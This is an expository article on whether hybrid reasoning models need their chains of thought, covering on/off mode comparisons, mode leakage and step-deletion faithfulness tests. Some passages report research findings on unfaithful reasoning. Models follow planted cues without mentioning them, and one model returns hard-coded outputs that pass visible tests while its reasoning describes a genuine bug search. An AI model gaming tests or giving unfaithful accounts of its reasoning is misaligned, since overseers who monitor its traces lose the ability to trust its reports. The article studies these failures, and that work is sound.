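# Do reasoning models need their reasoning traces? Step-necessity and faithfulness with reasoning switched on and off

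## Reasoning traces, the two modes, and what it means to need a step

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a question, it can answer straight away or first write out its working, which is called a *chain of thought*. The standard illustration comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when prompted for a bare answer. When the prompt included an example of worked reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer.

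Many current models have a switch for reasoning. In *reasoning mode* the model writes out its reasoning, often at length, before it replies; in *non-reasoning mode* it replies directly. A *hybrid model* uses a single set of weights (the learned numbers that make up the network) for both modes, so researchers can put the same question to the same network with reasoning on and off, and try to find out how much the written reasoning contributes. Some of the results look odd. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted reasoning sentences one at a time while a model they label Grok-4, from the company xAI, judged the sentiment of short reviews. They reported that the model changed its answers less often in reasoning mode than in non-reasoning mode. To interpret a result like that, we need to define which text counts as "the reasoning" in each mode and what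 it would mean for an answer to need it.

In theory, writing out steps should help a model reason. A transformer, the usual architecture for these models, runs its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass can therefore carry out a fixed sequence of operations, but struggles with a search whose length depends on what it finds, because it cannot choose each step based on the last or decide when to stop. Writing helps the model get past this limit by letting it record a partial result and read it back. The paper cites an idealised analysis by Merrill and Sabharwal, in which a transformer allowed t(n) written steps on an input of length n can simulate any Turing machine computation of t(n) steps.

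What a model writes seems to matter too. When Wei and colleagues had models write only a row of dots before answering, or give their reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. But all this applies to problems too deep for a single pass. A model that can answer in one pass doesn't need written reasoning, though it may still produce a lot of it.

Doubts about written reasoning are nearly as old as the technique. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called a chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but conceded that nobody could yet fully characterise the computation behind an answer. Turpin and colleagues produced the first evidence of unfaithful explanations in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always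 in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to pick that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the ordering. The same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the first intervention tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, editing the reasoning to see how the answer changed. In late 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a reasoning model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to think at length before replying. Hybrid models, including Qwen3 and xAI's Grok 4 Fast, spread during 2025.

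### The hidden trace and the visible steps

A reasoning model can produce two texts where earlier models produced one. The *hidden trace* is the reasoning it generates in a separate block before its reply. Makers of commercial models often withhold this trace from users. The *visible steps* are the step-by-step explanation in the reply itself. OpenAI withheld o1's raw trace and showed users a model-written summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to keep the trace free of training that might teach the model to tidy it up. OpenAI also taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer, so the explanation a user reads partly restates reasoning the model has already done in the trace.

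Models can write out reasoning steps even when reasoning mode is off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off the thinking mode of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and had a second model check the replies for at least one explicit inference, such as a calculation, a comparison or an elimination. It found one in 99.9% of replies to open-ended questions. Across five models, strict instructions to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers on such questions from near zero to roughly 40%, but lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Reasoning-style text in non-reasoning mode is *mode leakage*, and the drop in accuracy suggests that some of the leaked text had been helping the models answer correctly.

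So most comparisons of "on" with "off" involve written reasoning in both modes. The visible steps are the only written working in non-reasoning mode, whereas in reasoning mode they follow a hidden trace in which the model may already have reached its answer. An experimenter who deletes a sentence from the visible steps is therefore editing the working itself in non-reasoning mode, but something closer to a write-up of it in reasoning mode.

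### How a hybrid model changes mode

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, was trained to work with reasoning on or off. The largest models first learned to reason through fine-tuning on long worked solutions, then through *reinforcement learning on verifiable answers*, which rewards a model when its final answer is correct, whatever the reasoning contains. The team then added the non-reasoning mode by fine-tuning the models further on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The examples without reasoning had a "no think" flag in the user's message and, at the start of the model's turn, an empty thinking block, which is an opening marker and a closing marker with nothing between them. The smaller models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters plus one larger sparse model, got both modes mainly through *distillation*, which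 trains one model to imitate the outputs of another.

When someone uses the model, the switch is just text. A user can type the flag, and the model follows the last one in the conversation. A developer can instead set the `enable_thinking` argument of the chat template (the code that puts a conversation into the format the model expects) to False. The template then writes the empty block, and the model starts from where its reasoning would have ended. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) prints the prompts for both modes, and they differ only in the empty block and some trailing whitespace. This allows a very clean comparison, because the weights and the question stay the same and only a handful of tokens change.

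The whole network still runs when reasoning is off, however. The model has learned a tendency to answer directly after an empty block, and mode leakage arises when that tendency fails. Users can also choose something between the two modes by limiting the length of the trace. At the limit, the software breaks off the reasoning, inserts a sentence about limited time and closes the block, and the model answers from whatever it has written so far. The Qwen Team didn't explicitly train the model to do this; the ability emerged once it had learned both modes.

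Other developers put the switch elsewhere. The template for GLM-4.6V-Flash appends a "no think" flag to the user's messages, according to *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's prompt encoder takes a mode argument. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025) describes a single set of weights "steered via system prompts", the standing instructions that come before a conversation. xAI sells the two settings under separate model names. Its announcement does not give the wording of the prompts, so outside researchers cannot use it to confirm that nothing else differs between the two settings, whereas anyone can confirm this for Qwen3.

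### Three questions inside one word

*Faithfulness* is how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. No experiment measures that directly. Researchers who use the word have usually tested one of three narrower things: whether the model needs any reasoning to get the answer, whether a particular step affects the answer, or whether the text mentions what influenced the answer.

Take 17 × 24, and suppose that a model asked for the bare product gets it wrong. Allowed to write, it produces three steps:

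1. 17 × 20 = 340
2. 17 × 4 = 68
3. 340 + 68 = 408

This model needs its reasoning. In the terms of the field there is *whole-trace necessity*: the model loses the right answer when it gets no reasoning at all. Now delete the first step. The figure 340 is still there in the third, and the answer stays at 408. Delete the second instead, and 68 survives in the same way. Delete the third, and only an easy addition remains. *Step necessity*, the share of steps whose removal, one at a time, changes the final answer, is zero out of three, for a model that could not have managed without writing them. (*Step sufficiency* is the share of steps that, shown alone, still yield the original answer. Here the third step would do.)

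Suppose next that the question comes with a remark that a teacher got 418. The model writes 17 × 4 = 78, adds 78 to 340 and answers 418. The steps do affect the answer, since correcting 78 to 68 wherever it occurs would change the result to 408, but the text never mentions the teacher. Or the model might write "the teacher is probably right" and answer 418, when that answer was already fixed before it wrote anything. The text would then accurately report why the model answered 418, but writing it would not have affected the answer.

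Experiments have found cases of each kind. Basu and Chakraborty found that written steps raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 2% to 96%, while removing a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, planted cues in prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a given option, and tracked the probability of the final answer after every step. In some models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning guided the model towards the cued answer even when the model never acknowledged the cue. In QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, confidence in the cued answer stayed high and mostly flat, even when the model wrote that it had used the cue.

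Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes carrying the 1. This explanation comes after the answer, so it is not a chain of thought, but it suggests that a model's account of its arithmetic can follow the textbook method even when the network used a different one.

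Researchers disagree about which of these failures to call "unfaithful". Lewis-Lim and colleagues identify two lines of work, one that defines faithfulness as the answer's causal dependence on the text and one that looks for cues the text doesn't mention. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the second line's findings of unfaithfulness. They argue that any readable account has to compress a computation spread across a whole network, so a chain that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the chains that a hint test had flagged as unfaithful were faithful by other measures.

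The later version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2026) gives the most demanding definition, which requires causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. It also offers a rule of thumb that the more freely one can alter a step without affecting the conclusion, the more trivial the step is. This rule is not enough on its own. It makes the first two steps of the 408 solution look trivial, because the third repeats their results, but the model had to write them to reach the third.

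### Two routes to an answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) provides a single framework for these questions. Information can travel from the prompt (P) through the chain of thought (C) to the answer (A), written P → C → A, or directly from the prompt to the answer (P → A). Both routes are normally open, since a model can draw on the prompt as well as its reasoning when it writes the answer.

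They then define three properties of a whole trace. It is *sufficient* if H(A | C), the entropy or uncertainty that remains about the answer once the reasoning is known, is low. It is *complete* if I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known. It is *necessary* if perturbing the reasoning changes the answer, which only an intervention can establish. The properties are logically independent. They do not fully capture disclosure. The 418 solution is complete because its written sum determines the answer without the prompt, but a reader would not learn about the teacher from it.

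The main families of tests probe different parts of this picture.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What it probes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-trace necessity | Gives the model no reasoning | Whether P → A is enough for the right answer |
| Step necessity | Removes one step at a time | Whether P → C → A depends on that step |
| *Truncation test* | Cuts the reasoning off early and forces an answer | Whether the rest of C still changes the answer |
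| *Error propagation* | Plants a mistake in the reasoning and looks for a wrong answer | Whether A follows C when C conflicts with P |
| *Disclosure rate* | Plants a hint or bias in the prompt and, where it changes the answer, counts how often the model mentions it | Whether an influence from P reaches A without appearing in C |

When an edit to the reasoning changes the answer, and the change is more than chance variation between runs, the text carried information that affected the answer. An unchanged answer is much harder to interpret. The remaining steps may carry the same information, as they did for 408. The model may also be *re-solving*, that is, working the answer out afresh from the question, whatever steps it sees. In reasoning mode, information can also pass from the prompt through the hidden trace to the answer, bypassing the visible steps. A model could therefore depend heavily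 on its reasoning and still score near zero on a test that edits only the visible part.

This matters to anyone who reads traces to check on a model. When OpenAI announced o1, it suggested that it might one day monitor the hidden trace for signs that the model was manipulating a user, "assuming it is faithful and legible". Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought already present them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

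If a task is too hard for the model to solve without written reasoning, some of the work has to appear in the trace, where a reader has a chance of spotting a problem. If the model can solve the task without the trace, a trace that shows nothing wrong is weak evidence that the underlying process was sound. Jia and colleagues set out to train away several failures, including one in which a model asked to repair faulty code returns a table of hard-coded outputs that passes the visible tests, while its reasoning describes a genuine search for the bug.

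## Switching reasoning off altogether

The simplest test of whether a hybrid model needs its trace is to ask it the same questions with reasoning on and off and compare the scores. Most comparisons report only the two accuracies, which don't show how many individual answers changed. If reasoning corrects ten answers and spoils eight, the net gain is only two correct answers, even though reasoning affected the correctness of eighteen.

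Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, avoided this by sorting questions into four groups according to whether the model was right in each mode. They ran Qwen3 models of five sizes on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and had Qwen3-32B check each reply against the reference answer. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came out like this:

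| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without reasoning** | 19.32% | 5.38% |
| **Wrong without reasoning** | 12.32% | 62.98% |

The first column adds up to 31.64%, the model's accuracy with reasoning, and the first row to 24.70%, its accuracy without. Of the 31.64 points, 12.32 came from questions the model got wrong without reasoning. That is about 39% of its correct answers with reasoning (12.32 / 31.64), and it got the other 61% right either way. Reasoning also made some answers worse, since about 22% of those that were right without it were wrong with it.

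In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked which country administers Christmas Island. In non-reasoning mode it correctly answered Australia, but in reasoning mode it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Traces in this group often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "but I'm getting confused".

Some of these changes are luck. Models choose their words partly at random, so two runs in the same mode would disagree on some questions too. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right in either mode. A quarter of the time it will be wrong without reasoning and right with it, and a quarter of the time the reverse, though the trace makes no difference. Luck fills the two cells equally on average, which leaves the net gain of 6.94 points, or 22% of the correct answers, as the part it doesn't explain. The trace's real share therefore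 lies somewhere between 22% and 39%. (The sampling settings also differed slightly between the modes, since the team followed the official recommendation for each.)

Repeated runs would narrow this range. When the same team chose training questions for Qwen3-4B, they sampled six answers per question in each mode. They kept a question if the model got it right all six times with reasoning and never without, or at least five more times without reasoning than with it. Only 5,660 of 76,523 questions, about 7%, met either condition. In the single-run comparison on TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's two modes disagreed on 18% of questions. The selection criteria were strict, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement in a single run is unstable.

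### How the result changes with size and task

On TriviaQA the trace's share of correct answers falls steadily as models get larger.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Share of correct reasoning-mode answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.7% | 31.6% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.8% | 46.1% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 26% |
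| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% | 56.4% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.1% | 62.8% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.2% | 65.1% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 16% |

The number of rescued answers barely changes, though. The share falls mainly because larger models answer more questions correctly without reasoning. It drops from 19% to 5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but only from 27% to 24% on PopQA, which asks about less famous people and things. Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning can also hide changes in individual answers. On PopQA, reasoning rescued 4.09% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers and spoiled 4.10%, so the outcome changed on about 8% of questions while accuracy stayed almost the same.

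Reasoning makes fewer right answers wrong in mathematics than in factual recall. On GSM8K, switching it on changes a right answer to a wrong one on fewer than 2% of questions at every model size. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because a model can derive a calculation from the question, whereas thinking for longer about a half-remembered fact produces no new evidence.

Reasoning improves accuracy most on hard mathematics. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen3-8B averaged 29% without reasoning and 76% with it over 16 attempts per problem. Without reasoning, it still solved 66.7% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The trace is therefore not strictly necessary for many of these problems, but it makes success fairly reliable rather than occasional.

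Reasoning can also hurt on tasks that look mechanical, depending on the prompt. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on operations such as counting characters and recognising palindromes, with randomness turned off. On the palindrome task, with four solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B judged 95.2% of 800 strings correctly without reasoning and 88.6% with it. The published figures imply that 55 strings went from right to wrong and only 2 from wrong to right. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from real palindromes that the model failed to recognise. With no examples in the prompt, reasoning instead raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%.

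Gemma 4 31B, from Google, scored almost identically in both modes on the four easiest tasks, but the study reports that its average trace was zero tokens long. Either the model wrote no trace, in which case there was nothing to compare, or the software failed to record it. The problem is clearer with DeepSeek-R1-32B, whose "non-thinking" setting turned off the recording of the trace but not the reasoning itself. Its accuracy at finding the longest string in a list still differed between the settings, at 99.8% against 43.25%, and many of its replies in the supposed off condition were unusable. Larni and colleagues therefore treat the switch as a user setting, not as an experiment that isolates the trace. They also allowed 8,192 tokens with reasoning and only 2,048 without.

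Models of the same size also differ in how much they depend on written reasoning. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied the related case of models that use software tools over several turns of conversation. They deleted the traces from earlier turns but kept the actions, the results and the current turn's trace. Baichuan-M2-32B's success rate fell from 51.8% to 0.5%, whereas Qwen3-32B's stayed at about 40%. Old traces could help even when a model succeeded without them. Qwen3-8B completed one task with 6 tool calls when it had its old traces and 410 when it didn't, because it had to work out the same plan again.

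### The off condition still contains reasoning

A model with reasoning off can still write out its working, as the tests of DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this mode leakage by recording reply lengths and counting reflective words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". It compared Qwen3-8B in non-reasoning mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no reasoning mode. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B wrote 958 tokens per reply against the older model's 703. Across all its replies, Qwen3-8B used 646 reflective words, while the older model used none. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's replies were more than twice as long, at 4,062 tokens against 1,729.

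By these measures, switching reasoning off suppresses a great deal. Qwen3-8B used 83,703 reflective words on MATH500 in reasoning mode, and fewer than 1% as many with reasoning off. But reflective words capture only one style of reasoning. A second model, acting as judge, found reasoning in 92–100% of the replies that three Qwen3 models gave with reasoning off. The prompt in the paper's worked example tells the model to "reason step by step", so the visible steps in such a reply are partly a response to that instruction. The model can still read back and use those steps, which makes the off condition a poor substitute for no reasoning at all.

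Comparing Qwen3 with an older model also mixes up leakage with every other difference between them. The team therefore trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B themselves: one on solutions with long reasoning, one on direct solutions, and a hybrid on a mixture. They then looked for ways to reduce the leakage, and found that four changes to training shortened the hybrid's non-reasoning replies:

- using more data, up to 140,000 examples;
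- taking the reasoning and non-reasoning examples from different questions;
- moderately increasing the proportion of non-reasoning examples;
- teaching the model to reason first, and only then training it on both modes.

The final recipe combined the larger dataset with two-phase training. On MATH500, it cut non-reasoning replies from 1,086 tokens to 586 and reflective words from 5,917 to 522, with almost no effect on accuracy. But on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, accuracy without reasoning fell by 20 points.

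| Comparison | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Gap | Tokens without | Reflective words without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, one hybrid model | 86.1% | 77.4% | 8.7 points | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| MATH500, two separate models | 86.7% | 53.1% | 33.6 points | 430 | 0 |
| MMLU-STEM, original recipe | 84.7% | 81.0% | 3.7 points | 2,014 | 24,653 |
| MMLU-STEM, new recipe | 84.7% | 60.6% | 24.1 points | 957 | 4,017 |

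In both pairs of rows, accuracy with reasoning on barely changes, but the apparent benefit of reasoning is several times larger when less reasoning leaks into the off condition. Someone who tested only the leaky hybrids would conclude that the models could do nearly as well without their traces. Leaked reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because training on long solutions could also have improved the hybrid's direct answers. The paper doesn't separate these effects.

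### Separating the modes inside the network

Better training data reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Path-Lock Expert* that part of the problem is architectural, because the same parameters have to produce reasoning in one mode and suppress it in the other. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Path-Lock Expert gives every layer two copies of the feed-forward part, one per mode. The last mode flag in the prompt determines which copy is used for the entire response. During training, each example updates only its own mode's copy and the shared parts.

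The researchers applied this to a Qwen3-4B model and compared the result with ordinary training on both modes. With reasoning switched off, average answer length on AIME 2024 fell from 8,665 tokens to 4,101, reflective words fell from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer, and accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%. Accuracy with reasoning switched on held at about 60%.

This non-reasoning mode is cleaner in style, but 4,101 tokens is still a lot of working for a supposedly direct answer. Its training examples were replies from a larger Qwen3 model, filtered to exclude reflective words and excessive length. Training on these replies teaches the model to work through problems without saying "wait", but doesn't teach it to answer without working. The two modes also no longer share all their weights, which removes part of the reason for using hybrid models in this test. Some leakage remains despite this separation,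 and the researchers suspect that it comes through the shared attention parts.

The measurements depend on the set-up. With reasoning off, the standard Qwen3-4B averaged 4,636 tokens on AIME 2024 in the group's 2025 paper and 12,506 in its 2026 paper, with similar accuracy.

### When training without reasoning brings it back

Additional training after a model's release can also increase leakage. Developers sometimes train a hybrid model further by reinforcement learning in non-reasoning mode and report that it has become better at answering directly. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that much of this gain can come from the model returning to its reasoning mode.

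Three Qwen3 models were trained on mathematics with an empty thinking block in place and rewarded only for correct final answers. On 90 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its replies grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and reflective words rose from 1.3 to 13 per reply. The original model scored 74% in reasoning mode.

To measure how far a reply resembled reasoning, the team used the original model as a judge. For a reply y, they computed

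score(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ [log π₀(yₜ | p_T, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π₀(yₜ | p_N, y₍<ₜ₎)],

where π₀ is the original model's probability for each token, p_T is the question in reasoning mode and p_N is the question in non-reasoning mode. A high score means that the original model would have been more likely to write the reply as reasoning. After training, the 8B model's replies outscored the original model's own non-reasoning replies in 94% of pairings.

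A model might learn something new that looks similar, so resemblance doesn't prove that the leaked reasoning caused the gain. To test whether it did, Zhu's team intervened in the network in three ways.

Reinforcement learning had changed the model's weights from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW. The team exaggerated this change without further training by using W₀ + cΔW, with c above 1. Accuracy rose to at most 72%, below the original model's 74% in reasoning mode. The exaggerated models also began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, even though the template had already closed it and the reward did not require another. At c = 3, the marker appeared in 51% of replies. Across all the exaggerated models, it typically came 91% of the way through a reply, almost exactly where it appears in reasoning mode.

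**Activations.** Next they looked at the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. By running the same text through the original model in each mode, they identified eight directions at each layer that captured much of the difference between the modes. As the trained model generated its replies, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's:

h_trained ← h_trained + QQᵀ(h_original − h_trained),

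where the columns of Q are the eight directions. This removed 75% of the accuracy gain. Making the reverse swap gave the original model 50% of the gain with no training at all. Swapping eight random directions had almost no effect on the trained model, and eight directions chosen for their large overall variation removed 22%.

**Attention heads.** The empty thinking block can influence later tokens only through attention heads, the separate units that make up attention. Disabling attention to the block in the 5% of heads that attended to it most moved the original 8B model's predictions 72% of the way towards those of reasoning mode, on a measure of the difference between probability distributions. Doing the same in a random 5% of heads moved them 3%. The heads that carried most of the change from reinforcement learning were among those that attended most to the block. Copying the output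 of one of these heads from the trained model reproduced 44% of the shift in the 8B model's activations.

The activation result is the most direct evidence that leakage caused the gain, though it comes from one model and two attempts at each of 90 problems. The original model got 34 of 180 attempts right, the trained model 74, and the trained model with swapped activations 44. A quarter of the gain survived the swap, so leakage may not explain all of it. The team also found that, among replies to the same question, correct ones tended to look slightly more like reasoning than incorrect ones. Rewarding correct answers may therefore have pushed the model towards reasoning.

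The gap between modes in the on/off test can therefore shrink even if the model still needs reasoning just as much, because it may be doing more of that reasoning in the mode labelled "off".

### What the accuracy gap can establish

A large gap between the two modes, like Qwen3-8B's on AIME, is good evidence that the model needs something reasoning mode provides. The hidden trace is the obvious candidate, but different output limits, different sampling settings and poor non-reasoning training can also widen the gap. To attribute the gap to the trace, an experimenter has to use the same output limits and sampling settings in both modes and run each question several times in each.

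A small gap between accuracy with reasoning on and off is harder to interpret. It suggests that the model can manage without the hidden trace, but the model may still need to write out steps in its reply. Qwen3-1.7B scored 74% on GSM8K with reasoning off, whereas the far larger Kimi-K2.5 got almost nothing right on grade-school mathematics without written steps, so the small model almost certainly owed much of its score to working in its replies. A test of whether a model needs a reasoning trace at all therefore has to prevent working in the reply as well as the hidden trace, then check that the replies contain none. Strict instructions achieve this only some of the time, and discarding the replies that still show working could leave a sample of unusually easy questions.

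Even a perfectly clean version of this test would not show whether any particular step is necessary, because in non-reasoning mode the model writes a new response from the beginning instead of using the original trace with one step removed. A model may need its working without needing any single line of it, as in the 17 × 24 example. A step can also change the answer when the model doesn't need a trace at all. The model asked about Christmas Island could answer correctly without one, but something in its trace led it to the wrong country. Switching reasoning off shows that the trace as a whole made the difference, but finding the sentence responsible requires editing that trace while leaving the rest of it unchanged.

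## Removing one step at a time: how the step-necessity test works

Basu and Chakraborty turned deleting single sentences into a routine test. Their first version, from March 2026, covered ten models on four tasks, and a later revision covered sixteen models on six. The test only requires sending text and reading the reply, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. It costs one or two dollars per model and task.

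### The protocol

First the model answers a question in steps. For a film review, it is prompted to think through several reasoning steps and then conclude "positive" or "negative". Software splits the reply into sentences at the punctuation and discards any sentence under 15 characters. Each remaining sentence counts as a step, and replies with fewer than two steps are excluded from the sample.

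These rules can affect which steps and questions are scored. The equation 17 × 4 = 68 is 11 characters long, so a solution written only in equations like it could lose all its steps. Some models also often write fewer than two steps. In the first version, GPT-OSS-120B wrote at least two on 38% of medical questions, and Qwen3.5-397B did so on 20% of film reviews. The scores for these models cover only the questions where they wrote enough steps, and those questions may not be typical.

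For a reply with n steps, the researchers send 2n + 3 further requests, each of which repeats the question:

- n removals, each leaving out one step and showing the other n − 1;
- n single-step probes, each showing one step by itself;
- 3 shuffles, each showing all the steps in a random order.

A six-step reply therefore takes 15 requests. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the model always picks its most probable token and chance should have little effect.

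Let S be the full set of steps s₁ to sₙ, a the original answer, and f(q, T) the model's answer when it sees question q with steps T. Then

necessity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(q, S without sᵢ) ≠ a]

sufficiency = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(q, sᵢ alone) = a],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The revised paper combines them into a score called Step-Level Reasoning Capacity:

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

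Suppose a model writes six steps about a review. Removing either of two steps on its own changes the answer, and one step alone is enough to produce it. Necessity is then 2/6 ≈ 0.33, sufficiency is 1/6 ≈ 0.17, and SLRC is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6) ≈ 0.28, which the paper describes as moderate dependence. SLRC reaches 1 only if every step is necessary and no step is enough alone. It is 0 whenever no removal changes the answer, regardless of sufficiency, and it doesn't use the shuffle results.

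One of the paper's real examples is the review "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about it. Removing any one step left its answer unchanged, and each step alone was enough to produce that answer, so its SLRC is 0. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine steps, with 44% necessity and 67% sufficiency, which gives an SLRC of about 0.15. Removing its remark that "very, very" intensifies the criticism flipped its answer to positive.

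Basu and Chakraborty take this as a sign that MiniMax really uses its steps. But the request still contained the review, and MiniMax also answered "positive" when it saw the review with a single step saying that the tone conveys frustration, so the model may be unstable. The test counts any changed answer as dependence, so confusion raises the necessity score just as reasoning does. Nemotron-Ultra, for instance, had 88.7% necessity on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) but got only 43% of the problems right.

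A more convincing case comes from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. In the problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. With all its steps, the model answered $18. Without the subtraction step, it answered $32, which is 16 × 2, the mistake one would expect if it needed that step. The specific wrong answer is good evidence here, but the necessity score depends only on whether the answer changed. Six small models averaged 55% necessity on GSM8K.

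### Genuine, scaffolding and decorative

The first version of the paper sorted results by necessity and sufficiency alone, and labelled low necessity with high sufficiency "decorative". Kimi-K2.5 got that label on GSM8K, although it got almost nothing right there without writing steps. In the revision, the researchers address this by also asking each model 100 questions per task with an instruction to give only the answer. They compare that accuracy with the model's accuracy when it writes steps.

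| Category | Accuracy gained by writing steps | Step necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | More than 20 points | More than 20% |
| Scaffolding | More than 20 points | 20% or less |
| Decorative | 20 points or less | 20% or less |

Qwen3-0.6B's duck problem is an example of genuine dependence, because the model needs the written steps to reach the answer and fails when one is missing. Kimi-K2.5's reasoning on GSM8K is scaffolding, since the steps raise accuracy by 94 points but necessity is 1.4%. GPT-5.4's reasoning on film reviews is decorative, with necessity of 0.1%. Its accuracy with steps was 96.6%, so its accuracy without them would have to be below 76.6% to move it out of this category.

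The scheme has no name for a model that gains little from writing steps but often changes its answer when one is removed. MiniMax-M2.5 may be such a model. It had 37% necessity and 89.7% accuracy on film reviews, so it fits the description if it gets at least 69.7% right without writing steps. A model that knows a fact but reasons its way to a wrong answer would also fit, like the one that placed Christmas Island under the United Kingdom.

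Adding "scaffolding" is a real improvement, and it also concedes that low step necessity can't show by itself that a model ignores its reasoning.

### When the model works the answer out twice

Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 in two ways:

- Route A: 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408.
- Route B: 17 × 25 = 425, then 425 − 17 = 408.

Suppose that removing any step makes its route unusable, and that the model answers 408 as long as one complete route remains. With Route A alone, all three removals would change the answer, so necessity would be 100%. If the model also checks its work with Route B, deleting any one step leaves the other route complete. None of the five removals changes the answer, so necessity falls to 0%. Yet the model still depends on what it wrote, because deleting one step from each route would change the answer.

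Basu and Chakraborty argue that having several sound routes to an answer can't explain very low necessity. If a model had k independent routes, they say, necessity should be at least 1/k, so a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes. That many is implausible for a few sentences about a film.

The bound is wrong. It predicts necessity of at least 50% for two routes, but necessity in the example is 0. Adding more routes leaves it at 0, because deleting one step can break at most one route. The figure 1/k would be right for a model that picked one of its k routes at random and ignored the rest, because a deleted step would have a 1/k chance of being on the chosen route. But the objection is about the protection that spare routes provide, and such a model gets no protection from them.

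The arithmetic is also based on very little data. GPT-5.4's 0.1% on film reviews comes from a single changed answer in the whole run. The same arithmetic would imply infinitely many routes for Qwen3.5-122B, which scored 0.0%.

SLRC doesn't fix this. In the idealised example, no single step is sufficient, so the score is 0 × (1 − 0) = 0, the same as for a model that ignores everything it writes. The March version labelled the combination of low necessity and low sufficiency "random guess".

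The paper's better argument rests on the single-step probes. If a model were combining steps to reach its answer, one step alone shouldn't be enough, but in seven models a single step recovered the answer 68–99% of the time. Shuffling the steps also hardly affected GPT-5.4 on film reviews. The paper concludes that the models are probably matching patterns from individual cues.

This is quite persuasive for film reviews, because the word "slow" is enough to determine the answer, but it is weaker for mathematics. A late step often contains the answer or leaves only one easy sum to do, and because each probe repeats the question, the model can solve the problem again. Shuffled equations also keep all their results. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their estimates of decorative reasoning may be upper bounds.

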